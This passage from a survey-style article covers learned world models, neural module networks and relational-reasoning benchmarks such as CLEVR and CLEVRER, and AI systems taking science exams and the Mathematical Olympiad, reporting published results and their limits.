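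Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates an environment from a text description and lets a user explore it at 24 frames a second. It generates each frame from the description, the user's actions and earlier frames, without hand-written physics or a stored 3D model of the scene. Objects can stay in place for about a minute after they leave the view. At launch, DeepMind said that sessions were limited to a few minutes, the range of actions was narrow, the model had difficulty with several agents in one scene, and its versions of real places were inaccurate. So far, agents such as SIMA 2 have used it mainly for practice.

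Investors have put large sums into learned world models. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun regards large language models as a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded to build models of 3D space, announced a $1 billion round in February 2026. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Odyssey, a smaller rival, raised €267 million and that Amazon is one of its backers.

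These companies differ in what they mean by a world model. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, quotes LeCun's view that it lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Li emphasises the structure of space and time, such as how a garden looks from a new angle. A model could fit Li's description well and still give little help to an agent choosing what to do.

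### Realistic videos with the wrong outcome

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in 11 video models, not including Genie 3. It used pairs of nearly identical images in which a tiny difference decides the outcome, such as a box resting just before or just past the tipping point at a table's edge. Each model received one image at a time and generated a video of what would happen next. A pair counted as correct only if both videos showed the correct outcome, so random guessing would score 25%.

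The best model scored 18.3%. Scores fell below chance because the models usually generated the same outcome for both images, which always gets one of them wrong. Larger models and models specialised in physics did little better. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the best model reached 73.7%, so it could often generate the outcome but usually could not predict it.

Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model that can read images and answer in text, did much better on the same images. It solved 87.3% of the pairs based on real scenes, compared with 31.3% for the best video model. When it was allowed to write small programs to measure the image, it solved 93.3%. Measurement also raised its accuracy from 74.2% to over 99% on a set of simulated scenes that moved gradually across the tipping point.

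Luo and colleagues also let it rebuild the scene in a physics engine, which changed only 4 of 761 answers. For these problems, nearly all the difficulty lay in measuring the scene, the step that Battaglia's model had skipped. However, the tasks were chosen so that a single quantity decided the answer, and a physics engine might help more when many objects collide.

### Othello boards and Manhattan streets

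A model trained mainly to predict text judged physical outcomes better than models trained to predict video. This raises the possibility that language models form world models without anyone designing them. Two studies of small transformers reached different conclusions about this.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The transformer never received the rules or a picture of the board, but almost all the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the transformer's internal signals. The probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when it used signals from an untrained transformer.

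A probe might find information that the transformer does not use, so the researchers changed the internal signals to make the probe read a different colour on one square. The transformer then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is strong evidence that the network computed the board position and used it.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave a legal next turn and usually found a valid route. However, two journeys that end at the same junction should allow the same onward routes, and the networks often treated them differently. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted the networks' output and found that the map included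 streets that do not exist, some of them running over others. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns cut one network's success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

The training data explains part of the difference. Networks trained on random journeys handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes, and an Othello network trained on random games did far better on the same consistency tests than one trained on championship games. Random games reach positions that good players avoid. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator failed for a similar reason, since it was least accurate where it had little training data.

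Both studies used small networks trained on a single task, so they provide little evidence about how complete the world models of today's language models are. They do show that a network can form a world model on its own, and that accurate next-step predictions do not prove it has formed one.

### Did the simulator module survive?

World simulation has lasted better than most parts of the modular programme. Dreamer and V-JEPA 2 each have a separate component that predicts the results of actions. π0.7 can use a separate world model, and SIMA 2 has trained inside one. Prediction suits a separate module because a world model can learn through self-supervised training before anyone has chosen a task or a reward.

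The simulators still in use, however, lack much of what the early designers built in. Battaglia's engine had hand-written physics and explicit objects, and PLATO kept only the objects. Dreamer, V-JEPA 2 and Genie 3 have neither, and MuZero's model does not even have to describe the world. Many capable agents have no separate simulator. MR.Q performs comparably to Dreamer without planning ahead, and language-model agents usually plan in text, using whatever world model their weights acquired in training.

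Hand-written physics engines are still used, but mostly outside the agent. The MuJoCo engine, for example, generated PLATO's training videos and the simulated scenes in *The Flip Test*. Luo and colleagues now suggest bringing such engines back in, with an agent that measures the scene, calls a physics engine when it needs one, and passes the result to a video model that draws it. This division of labour resembles the designs of the 2010s, except that a general-purpose model would decide when to run the simulator and would itself write the description of the scene.

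## Relational reasoning: module networks, symbolic pipelines and attention

Someone might ask the household robot for the cup to the left of the kettle. To find it, the robot must compare the positions of two objects, which takes more than recognising cups and predicting how they fall. *Relational reasoning* means drawing conclusions from the relations between things rather than from each thing alone. In the 2010s, researchers mostly tested it with questions about pictures. These questions suited a hand-assembled design because a program can build a network with the same structure as the question.

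### "All the dogs are black" as a program

Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced this idea in *Neural Module Networks* (2015). Their system has a stock of small networks, each meant for one operation, and connects a different selection of them for each question. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes:

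equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

In their version, the program runs as follows:

1. An object detector draws boxes around everything in the picture that might be an object.
2. The find module gives each box a probability of containing a dog.
3. The filter module takes these probabilities and lowers them for any dog that isn't black.
4. The count module turns each of the two lists into a number.
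5. The equal module compares the numbers and answers true or false.

Suppose the picture shows a black dog, a brown dog and a chair. The find module might return 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02, and the filter module 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. This gives counts of about two and one, so the answer is false. If the modules do what their names suggest, a person can check every step.

People chose the modules and the interface between them, which was mostly a list of probabilities. Training set the contents of all the modules together, usually from the final answers alone. In the original design, people also wrote the rules that arranged the modules, based on a grammatical analysis of the question. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that these rules failed on many complicated questions. When they failed, they defaulted to a generic "what thing" fragment, so the resulting network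 ignored the question's structure. Later systems instead trained a network to write the layout as a program, but that network first needed thousands of examples of correct programs.

### CLEVR and the relation network

Ordinary questions about photographs made poor tests, because a network could often guess the answer without using the picture. One network learned to answer "snow" whenever it was asked what covered the ground. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed *CLEVR* to remove such shortcuts. Their software generates pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, along with questions such as how many green objects are the same size as the green metal block. Every question comes with the program that answers it, so researchers can see which kinds of step a model gets wrong.

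People answered 92.6% of the questions correctly. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 41.8%, and a standard image network joined to a language network scored 52.3%. The best early system, which added attention, reached 68.5%.

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, suspected that the networks could see the objects well enough but could not compare them. They added a *relation network*, which computes

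RN(O) = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

Here O is a set of objects, q is a list of numbers that represents the question, and f and g are small neural networks. g takes each pair of objects together with q. The program adds up g's outputs for all pairs, and f turns the sum into an answer.

Four convolutional layers reduce a 128 × 128 pixel picture to an 8 × 8 grid, and the relation network treats each cell as an object, whether it contains a cube, part of a cube or only background. The 64 cells form 64² = 4,096 pairs. Because the same function g handles every pair, the network has to learn what "same size" means only once, whereas a fully connected network that received all the cells together would have to learn it separately for each pair.

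With this addition, a fairly simple network scored 95.5% on CLEVR. Santoro and colleagues also built an easier test with flat coloured shapes, which separates relational questions from questions about a single object. The relation network scored above 94% on both. When they replaced it with an ordinary fully connected network, that network still scored above 94% on single-object questions but only 63% on relational ones. It scored 52.3% on questions about the nearest or furthest object.

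The relation network is a module in the sense that its designers gave it one job, but they specified only that it does this job by comparing things in pairs. Training determined what counts as an object and which relations matter. A transformer's attention also compares every piece of its input with every other piece, so later networks had much of this bias toward pairwise comparison without a special module.

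### A general network reaches 97.6%

A few weeks later, even the comparison of pairs turned out to be unnecessary for CLEVR. Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors*, used an ordinary image network and let the question adjust it. A language network reads the question and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map F, the grid of values that one filter produces:

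F′ = γ(q) · F + β(q)

The question can therefore strengthen a feature, switch it off or reverse it. For a question about yellow things, for example, the network can strengthen a feature that responds to yellow. No part of the design is specific to objects, pairs or steps of reasoning.

| System | Example programs used in training | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 92.6% |
| Image and language networks with attention, retuned | None | 76.6% |
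| Module network with learned layouts | Yes | 83.7% |
| Program writer with modules | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Program writer with modules | 700,000 | 96.9% |
| Relation network | None | 95.5% |
| Image network adjusted by the question | None | 97.6% |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable, because the adjusted network started from an image network pretrained on photographs and the relation network did not. But the module networks did no better, even with the advantage of example programs.

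Perez and colleagues also found signs of learned specialisation. In the first adjusted layer, γ and β were similar for questions about the same property, such as asking for a colour and comparing two colours. In the last, they were similar for questions that needed the same operation, so comparisons of colour, shape and size formed a group. The network had learned something like the division between find and compare, which nobody had designed into it.

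However, it could give inconsistent answers, which a symbolic program that had counted correctly could not. For one picture, it correctly counted two yellow things and two cyan things, but answered "no" when asked whether there were as many yellow things as cyan, whether there were more, and whether there were fewer. Its error rate also rose from around 1.5% on questions that took ten steps or fewer to around 5.5% on those that took 17 or more.

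Designers of symbolic systems responded by reducing the labels they needed. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a *neuro-symbolic system*, in which neural networks pass their output to a program that works on explicit symbols. The system learned to translate questions into programs using only pictures, questions and answers, with fewer than 10% of CLEVR's training pictures. People still had to write the set of operations, label the objects in 4,000 pictures to train the detector, and arrange the lessons from easy to hard. The system matched or beat the best earlier results, so CLEVR results no longer separated the two approaches.

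### New combinations of familiar things

CLEVR's standard test uses the same mixture of objects and questions as its training data. It is harder to handle familiar things in new combinations. Most people have never had to check whether a violin is under a car, but they can do so easily. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) isolated this ability in a test called SQOOP. Each picture shows five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

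In the hardest version, whenever a given character came first in a training question, the second character was always the same. A network might train on questions that paired A with B, then have to answer questions that paired A with every other character. All versions had about a million training examples, but the examples were more varied in some versions than in others.

The best module network used three modules connected as a tree. Two each received the picture and the name of one character, and the third received their results and the relation. This network made almost no errors even in the hardest version. MAC, a general network that applies attention repeatedly, had an average error rate of 13.7%, and FiLM, a later version of the network by Perez and colleagues, had 34.7%. Both had error rates below 1% when training covered all the pairs, so they could do the task but did not reliably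 extend it to pairs left out of training. The relation network failed to learn SQOOP even with all the pairs.

The tree worked because it kept the search for one character separate from the search for the other. The same three modules did barely better than guessing when connected in a chain, with each passing its result to the next, so modularity alone did not explain the difference.

Bahdanau and colleagues then made the choice between the tree and the chain part of training. The table shows the error rates in the hardest version for modules with separate weights for each word and for modules with shared weights that the word adjusts.

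| Starting probability of the tree | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Learning the layout therefore kept most of the advantage when the tree started with even odds, but lost it when the tree started with low odds. The researchers consider even a 10% starting probability lucky, because more complicated questions allow an enormous number of layouts.

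Another experiment fixed the tree but let training decide which words each module received. The error rate was 27.2% with one partner per character, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. As with the rotated characters in Omniglot, a little more variety in the data replaced much of the knowledge a designer would otherwise have built in.

Designers also have to decide how finely to divide the work. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) compared using one module for everything, one for each group of related tasks (such as recognising colours) and one for each single task (such as recognising green). Using one module per group generalised best. Dividing the work helped most in the layers that first process the picture, which designers had usually left undivided. The experiments used simple artificial pictures and supplied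 the correct layout of modules, so they tested the division under favourable conditions.

Theory suggests why the right division is hard to learn. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, consider eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour, with two options for each feature. Each object also has its own position number. A network that must learn which turns lead to each object can rely on the three features or on the position numbers. Both fit the training data, but only the features help with an object the network has not seen. Four objects chosen at random are enough to work out the feature-based part of the task 91% of the time, while the part based on position numbers requires all eight.

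Jarvis and colleagues derived exactly how training proceeds in linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. Undivided networks always mixed the rule with feature-based information. Modular networks learned the rule separately only if the boundary between modules perfectly isolated the feature-based information. The researchers found the same pattern in a convolutional network that read handwritten numbers. A designer needs to know the task's structure beforehand to draw such a boundary.

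### Did the modules do what their names suggested?

Even with the right layout, a find module might not find anything. Researchers had usually checked whether modules did their jobs by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues measured it, providing the most direct evidence on module faithfulness.

Their main test was NLVR2, in which a system sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. Guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers gave the module network the correct program for each sentence, so any failure had to come from the modules, not the layout. For 536 examples, people marked the boxes that each module should have chosen.

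The score combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the module's chosen boxes that are right, and recall, R, is the share of the right boxes that it chose:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A find module that picks one of two dogs and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The detector sometimes produced no suitable box, which limited the best possible average F1 to 0.89.

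| System | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, a transformer without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules with a counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules with a small counter that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module's words isolated | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same small counter, with pretrained find and filter modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
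| The small counter with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network nearly matched the transformer, but its modules barely performed the functions they were named for. Its precision and recall each averaged 0.39, but its F1 was only 0.11 because the two were rarely high on the same example.

The flexible counter largely explains this. It received the visual features of the boxes as well as the find module's probabilities, so it could learn to recognise the relevant objects itself. In one case, it correctly counted three objects although find had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. Training rewarded the correct count, so it did little to improve find. A counter that only adds probabilities cannot recognise objects itself, so its total is right only if the earlier modules are right. But small errors can add up, and 20 empty boxes with a probability of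 5% each are counted as one object.

The word representations also let one module do another's work. The module network was built on LXMERT, which processes the whole sentence before any module runs. In the phrase "red car", the representation of "car" may therefore already include "red", so the find module can select red cars directly, leaving nothing for the filter to remove. In another example, find[llamas] missed every llama in the picture, apparently because the sentence mentioned eating and none of them was eating. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by hiding the other words from each module.

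As a second remedy, they trained the find and filter modules beforehand on pictures with labelled objects. Together, the two changes raised F1 to 0.47, about half the ceiling, but accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than with the flexible counter. Faithfulness still varied greatly with the object. In the best version, find scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins. This variation matters for supervising such a system by reading its intermediate results.

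The researchers found similar problems in DROP, a test of questions about written passages. When they removed the module that picks the largest number, the program for a question about the longest touchdown became find[touchdown], and the find module also had to work out which touchdown was longest. Adding a module that could answer directly from the text, without any of the others, improved the answers but made the other modules less faithful. Training some modules on automatically generated examples of their correct outputs, though, made the whole set considerably more faithful and even improved the answers slightly.

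Results were mixed on whether faithful modules cope better with new combinations. On NLVR2, the researchers tested longer programs, programs with more filters and unfamiliar pairs of modules. The faithful versions did no better, and the least faithful tended to do best. On DROP, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. This large gain may be specific to this kind of test, because a minimum module has little chance of finding minimums if it was never trained to do so.

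### CLEVRER: collisions, causes and what might have happened

Symbolic pipelines had a better chance with videos, because questions about causes need several kinds of processing. For *CLEVRER*, Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) generated 20,000 five-second videos of objects sliding and colliding on a table. The questions are descriptive (what happened), explanatory (what caused it), predictive (what happens next) or counterfactual (what would have happened without a certain object).

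Their pipeline, Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning (NS-DR), has four parts. Suppose the question is which event would happen without the rubber sphere:

1. A detector lists the objects in each frame, with their colour, material, shape and position.
2. A motion predictor treats the objects as points in a graph and calculates how they affect one another. To answer this question, the system deletes the sphere and all its links from the graph, then runs the predictor again to get a new list of collisions.
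3. A language network translates the question, and each possible answer, into a program.
4. Ordinary Python code runs the programs and checks whether each suggested collision is on the new list.

For NS-DR, people labelled the objects in 4,000 frames, provided 1,000 example programs and wrote the code for every operation, including one that traces an event back to its causes. Yi and colleagues call NS-DR an "oracle model" and present it as a first step rather than a practical system.

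NS-DR did far better than existing networks on questions about causes. A version of MAC with information about the objects nearly matched it on descriptive questions but scored 22.3% on explanatory ones, compared with NS-DR's 79.6%. Counterfactual questions remained hard for both. NS-DR judged 74.1% of the individual options correctly but got every option right on 42.2% of questions. Yi and colleagues blame the motion predictor, which became less accurate over longer periods.

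*Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021) introduced a successor, DCL, which no longer needed labelled objects but still needed example programs. DCL stores collisions as a table of scores, one for each pair of objects in each sampled frame, and its program reads causes and their order from this table. DCL raised the counterfactual score only to 46.5%.

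### Aloe and its object module

In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), Ding, Hill and colleagues replaced most of this pipeline with a transformer. Their DeepMind system, Aloe, has no question parser, motion predictor or symbolic program. A network called MONet first divides each frame into a fixed number of regions, which roughly correspond to objects, and describes each region with a list of numbers. The transformer receives these lists for all the frames, together with the words of the question, and produces the answer. During training, it must also predict object descriptions that have been hidden from it, a form of self-supervised learning.

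The table gives the percentage of questions that each system answered completely correctly.

| System | Counterfactual | Predictive | Explanatory | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC with object information | 25.1 | 42.9 | 22.3 | 86.4 |
| NS-DR | 42.2 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| DCL | 46.5 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| Aloe | 75.6 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Aloe without hidden-object prediction | 68.7 | 82.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
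| Aloe with attention between whole frames | 55.1 | 73.5 | 87.4 | 80.6 |
| Aloe without object-based input | 32.4 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| Aloe without attention | 9.9 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 45.4 |

Aloe beat both symbolic pipelines on all four question types, with the largest lead on counterfactuals. It needed no labels except the answers, and it roughly matched the earlier systems with 50% to 60% of the training data.

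But the researchers did not train Aloe as a single network. They trained its perception module, MONet, beforehand on individual frames, and they chose its task, which was to separate a picture into objects. When they replaced MONet with a standard image network pretrained on CLEVR questions, the counterfactual score fell from 75.6% to 32.4%, and Aloe scored below NS-DR and DCL in all four columns. Aloe therefore outperformed the pipelines when it applied attention to the objects MONet supplied, but not when it applied attention to image patches.

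The comparison is still evidence against the later parts of the pipelines. Learned attention outperformed the hand-written logic and explicit motion predictor it replaced. It also transferred more easily, since Aloe handled two other tests with the same design, while NS-DR's code would need rewriting for any task that wasn't about collisions.

The ACRE benchmark shows combinations of objects on a machine that lights up if any of them is a "Blicket". If A and B together light the machine, and B alone does too, nobody can tell whether A is a Blicket. In one version of the test, Aloe answered 94.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 16.1% for a neuro-symbolic system. This is good evidence against the view that networks can only learn which things occur together. However, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they used only artificial scenes and that attention weights are harder to interpret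 than symbolic programs.

An assembled system soon retook the lead on CLEVRER. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*, by another group (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021), replaced the learned motion predictor with a physics engine. The system, VRDP, estimates each object's starting speed and direction from the frames before its first collision, then its mass and bounciness from what happens afterwards. Since the engine is differentiable, the program can adjust these values until the simulated paths match the video. It then reruns the simulation without the object named in the question.

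VRDP improved on the best earlier results by 4.5% for predictive questions and 11.5% for counterfactual ones. Its hand-written physics engine corrected the weakness in NS-DR, which was inaccurate prediction, but limited the kinds of scenes the system could handle. The engine contains equations for friction, air resistance and collisions between rigid objects on a flat surface. These suit CLEVRER, whose videos also come from a physics engine, but would not help with a question about a dog or a pouring liquid.

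### General multimodal models on the same kinds of test

Large models that accept both pictures and text have since taken over most visual question answering, without a module for relations or a designed list of objects. In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested one of them, InternVL2.5, on CLEVR without training it further for the task. It scored 90.3%, slightly below the 92.6% that people scored in the original CLEVR study. LEFT and NeSyCoCo, two neuro-symbolic systems that learned their concepts from CLEVR data, did better, scoring 99.5% and 99.7%.

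InternVL2.5 answered more than 98% of questions about an object's properties correctly and did equally well on questions comparing properties, but it got only 74.6% of counting questions right. People had also found counting hard, but less so, scoring 86.7%.

NePTune brings back the module network, but builds it from general-purpose models. A language model turns the question into a Python program, a detector proposes objects, and InternVL2.5 answers a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the object in the red box is blue. The program uses InternVL2.5's confidence in "yes" as a probability. To combine "brown" and "dog", it takes the lower probability, and to count objects, it adds the probabilities.

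This raised the counting score to 87.1% and the overall score to 92.7%. But it lowered the score for comparing properties from 98.6% to 91.9%, because judgements such as "same shape" were less reliable when the program requested them separately. ViperGPT, an earlier system that also writes programs but makes a definite decision at each step, scored only 36.1%. One wrong decision can make all the later steps fail, as happened with the robot butlers.

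Some networks still have trouble with new combinations of familiar features. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes CoGenT, a version of CLEVR that tests this by showing certain shapes in one set of colours during training and another during testing. In a related experiment with CLEVR pictures, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that image networks with perfect scores on familiar combinations averaged between 25% and 99% on new ones. Results often varied widely between training runs, and larger networks were not reliably better. The experiment tested ordinary image networks rather than general multimodal models, which have seen far more combinations in training.

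InternVL2.5 dates from late 2024, and newer models may count much better, but exact quantities may still be a weak point. In *The Flip Test*, Gemini 4 Argon also made fewer mistakes when it could write short programs to measure the picture.

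## Two exams: school science and olympiad mathematics

Software generated the pictures and questions in CLEVR and CLEVRER, so designers could copy the structure of the test into their systems. Exams written for people have less of this structure to copy. Assembled systems and general models have both attempted New York State's science exam for 8th-grade pupils, who are about 13, and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

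### Aristo's eight solvers

Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, grew out of an older plan to encode textbooks by hand. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a 2003 pilot project in which people encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and the end-of-chapter questions. A larger successor, Project Halo, gave subject experts tools for entering knowledge quickly, but it never acquired textbook knowledge reliably on a large scale and could not handle questions in unrestricted English. The institute relaunched the work as Aristo in 2013. This time, software would collect most of the knowledge, and the system would receive every question exactly as the examiners had written it.

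By 2019, Aristo had eight solvers, each of which gave every answer option a confidence score. Three of them used search and word statistics. The simplest looked for a sentence that stated an answer outright. Another measured how strongly the words in a question were associated with the words in each option:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a short stretch of text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both. Suppose "infection" occurs in 1% of ten-word stretches and "microorganisms" in 0.1%. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.001% of stretches. If they actually occur together in 0.02%, the ratio is 20, which suggests microorganisms are a good answer to a question about infections. The third solver in this group linked questions to answers through a list of 5,000 scientific terms.

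Three more solvers used reasoning methods. The tuple solver connected short facts into a graph. Multee judged how far each retrieved sentence implied an answer, then combined those judgements. The qualitative solver handled only questions about how increasing or decreasing one quantity affects another. The last two solvers, AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa, were built on BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained to predict missing words in large amounts of text.

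One question asks how the particles in a block of iron are affected when the block melts. The options are that they gain mass, contain less energy, move more rapidly or increase in volume. Three of the solvers would approach it as follows:

1. The search solver joins the question to each option in turn and looks for the combination in 280 gigabytes of web pages and science texts. An option's score is the search engine's score for the best matching sentence. This works well if some page says almost directly that particles move faster in melting iron.
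2. The tuple solver works with facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "heat – speeds up – particles". It searches for the graph of facts that best connects the question to each option. For this question, it might need one fact that links melting to heat and another that links heat to faster movement.
3. The language-model solver takes up to ten sentences from the search solver and puts them in front of the question and one option. The network converts this whole text into a single number. Once it has done so for all four options, softmax turns the four numbers into probabilities. Nobody specifies how melting, heat and movement are related.

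The qualitative solver also answered this question. It retrieved a sentence saying that particles move faster as their heat increases, then matched "heat" with "melted" and "faster" with "more rapidly". If the question had contained "cooled" instead of "melted", the solver would have switched to "contain less energy". Although grouped with the reasoning solvers, it too was based on BERT, which the researchers had trained further on 3,800 practice questions.

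A final program combined the scores:

confidence = σ( β₀ + Σₛ βₛ · cₛ )

Here cₛ is solver s's confidence in an option, corrected for that solver's reliability on training questions, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Aristo learned the weights β during training, so more useful solvers counted for more. Apart from the retrieved sentences, the solvers shared little before this last step. If the tuple solver found only half of a chain of facts, no other solver could complete it. Aristo's many methods therefore had little of the cooperation that Goertzel wanted from OpenCog.

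### From 59.3% to 91.6%

In 2016, the best system in a challenge on 8th-grade science scored 59.3%. Three years later, Aristo scored 91.6% on 119 unseen questions from the New York exam. The table also gives results for 632 questions from the 12th-grade exam and for 1,172 hard questions from various school tests. The researchers chose the hard questions because both the search solver and the word-association solver got them wrong, so those solvers have no score in the last column.

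| Solver | 8th grade | 12th grade | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 66.6% | 41.2% | – |
| Word association | 69.1% | 47.0% | – |
| Scientific terms | 67.7% | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Tuple solver | 61.4% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
| Multee | 68.9% | 56.0% | 37.4% |
| AristoBERT | 86.6% | 75.5% | 57.6% |
| AristoRoBERTa | 88.2% | 82.3% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 91.6% | 83.5% | 64.3% |

On the 8th-grade exam, AristoRoBERTa alone answered 105 questions correctly, and the complete system answered 109. Some of that gain may have come from combining two language models rather than from the older solvers. On the hard questions, the complete system did slightly worse than AristoRoBERTa alone. It had a larger advantage on a set of 2,376 easier questions, scoring 87.0% compared with AristoRoBERTa's 82.9%. Search and word statistics work best when the answer is written down somewhere, which is more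 often true of easy questions.

The language models had two main advantages. First, their general training taught them a lot of vocabulary and everyday knowledge that nobody had to extract as facts. To separate iron filings from black pepper, for example, a solver needs to know about magnets, but also to have some idea of what pepper is and how the answer would change if the filings were under water.

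Second, they could learn from exams in other subjects. The researchers trained BERT further, first on about 88,000 English comprehension questions from Chinese schools and then on about 9,000 science questions. To build AristoRoBERTa, they replaced BERT with RoBERTa, which had been trained on much more text, and gave it similar further training. This raised the 12th-grade score by almost seven points. Improving the tuple solver would have required better facts or better rules for linking them.

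Clark and colleagues left out questions with diagrams and questions that require a written answer, so the 91.6% is not a score for the whole exam. To test whether the models relied on shortcuts, they also gave a retrained AristoRoBERTa only the answer options. It scored 37.8% on the 8th-grade exam, so the options contain some clues to the answers, but not nearly enough to explain the main result.

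Adding four options chosen to confuse the model hurt its performance more. Even after it was trained on such questions, its 12th-grade score fell from 75.3% to 58.0%. For example, it had correctly answered that the condition of the air outdoors is called "weather", but switched to "gradient" when that was among the options.

One older part, the search solver, remained useful because it supplied information. It still passed sentences to the language models, much as programs around today's language models look up documents for them, and the models took over inferring what those sentences implied. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to interpret exactly how the models used the sentences.

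### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder to pass by looking things up. Contestants, all pre-university students, get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six new problems, and they must prove their answers. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

In 2024, Google DeepMind entered the problems into two assembled systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof handled the rest.

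AlphaGeometry divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies rules of geometry to the facts it has, such as which angles are equal, and keeps adding their consequences. Often this does not reach the conclusion, because the proof needs a point or line that is not in the original diagram. There are endless possible additions, so the language model suggests one. The engine then works out what follows from it, and the two keep alternating. AlphaGeometry 2 runs several such searches that share their results.

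Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad shows why the suggestion matters. In a triangle ABC, L is the midpoint of side AB and I is the point where the lines that halve the triangle's angles meet. The task is to prove that two particular angles add up to 180 degrees. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the system added a point E on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. E therefore lies on the circle with diameter AB, whose centre is L, so L is equally far from A, B and E. The new point also creates several pairs of similar triangles, which the proof needs. The system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

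That formal language was also the system's main limitation. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the language could express 88% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66% in the first version. The system solved 84% of all the problems, up from 54%. It therefore solved about 95% of the problems it could express, and three quarters of its failures were on problems the language could not express. The designers had to extend the language before better reasoning could help with those.

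AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It combines a pretrained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, the game-playing program that preceded MuZero. Few people write proofs in Lean, so the team first trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, and it learned from every proof verified in Lean, which made it better at the next problems. During the olympiad, it also generated variations of the contest problems and practised on them.

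Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants had solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People had to translate the problems into formal language beforehand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. No contestant has that long, so the score doesn't show how the systems would have placed under exam conditions.

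### The olympiad in ordinary language

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that, a year later, a version of Gemini read the official problems without translators, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points. OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had also solved five.

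| Year | System | Problems solved | Limit | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 | None; up to three days | Two prominent mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 5 | 4.5-hour contest limit | Olympiad coordinators |
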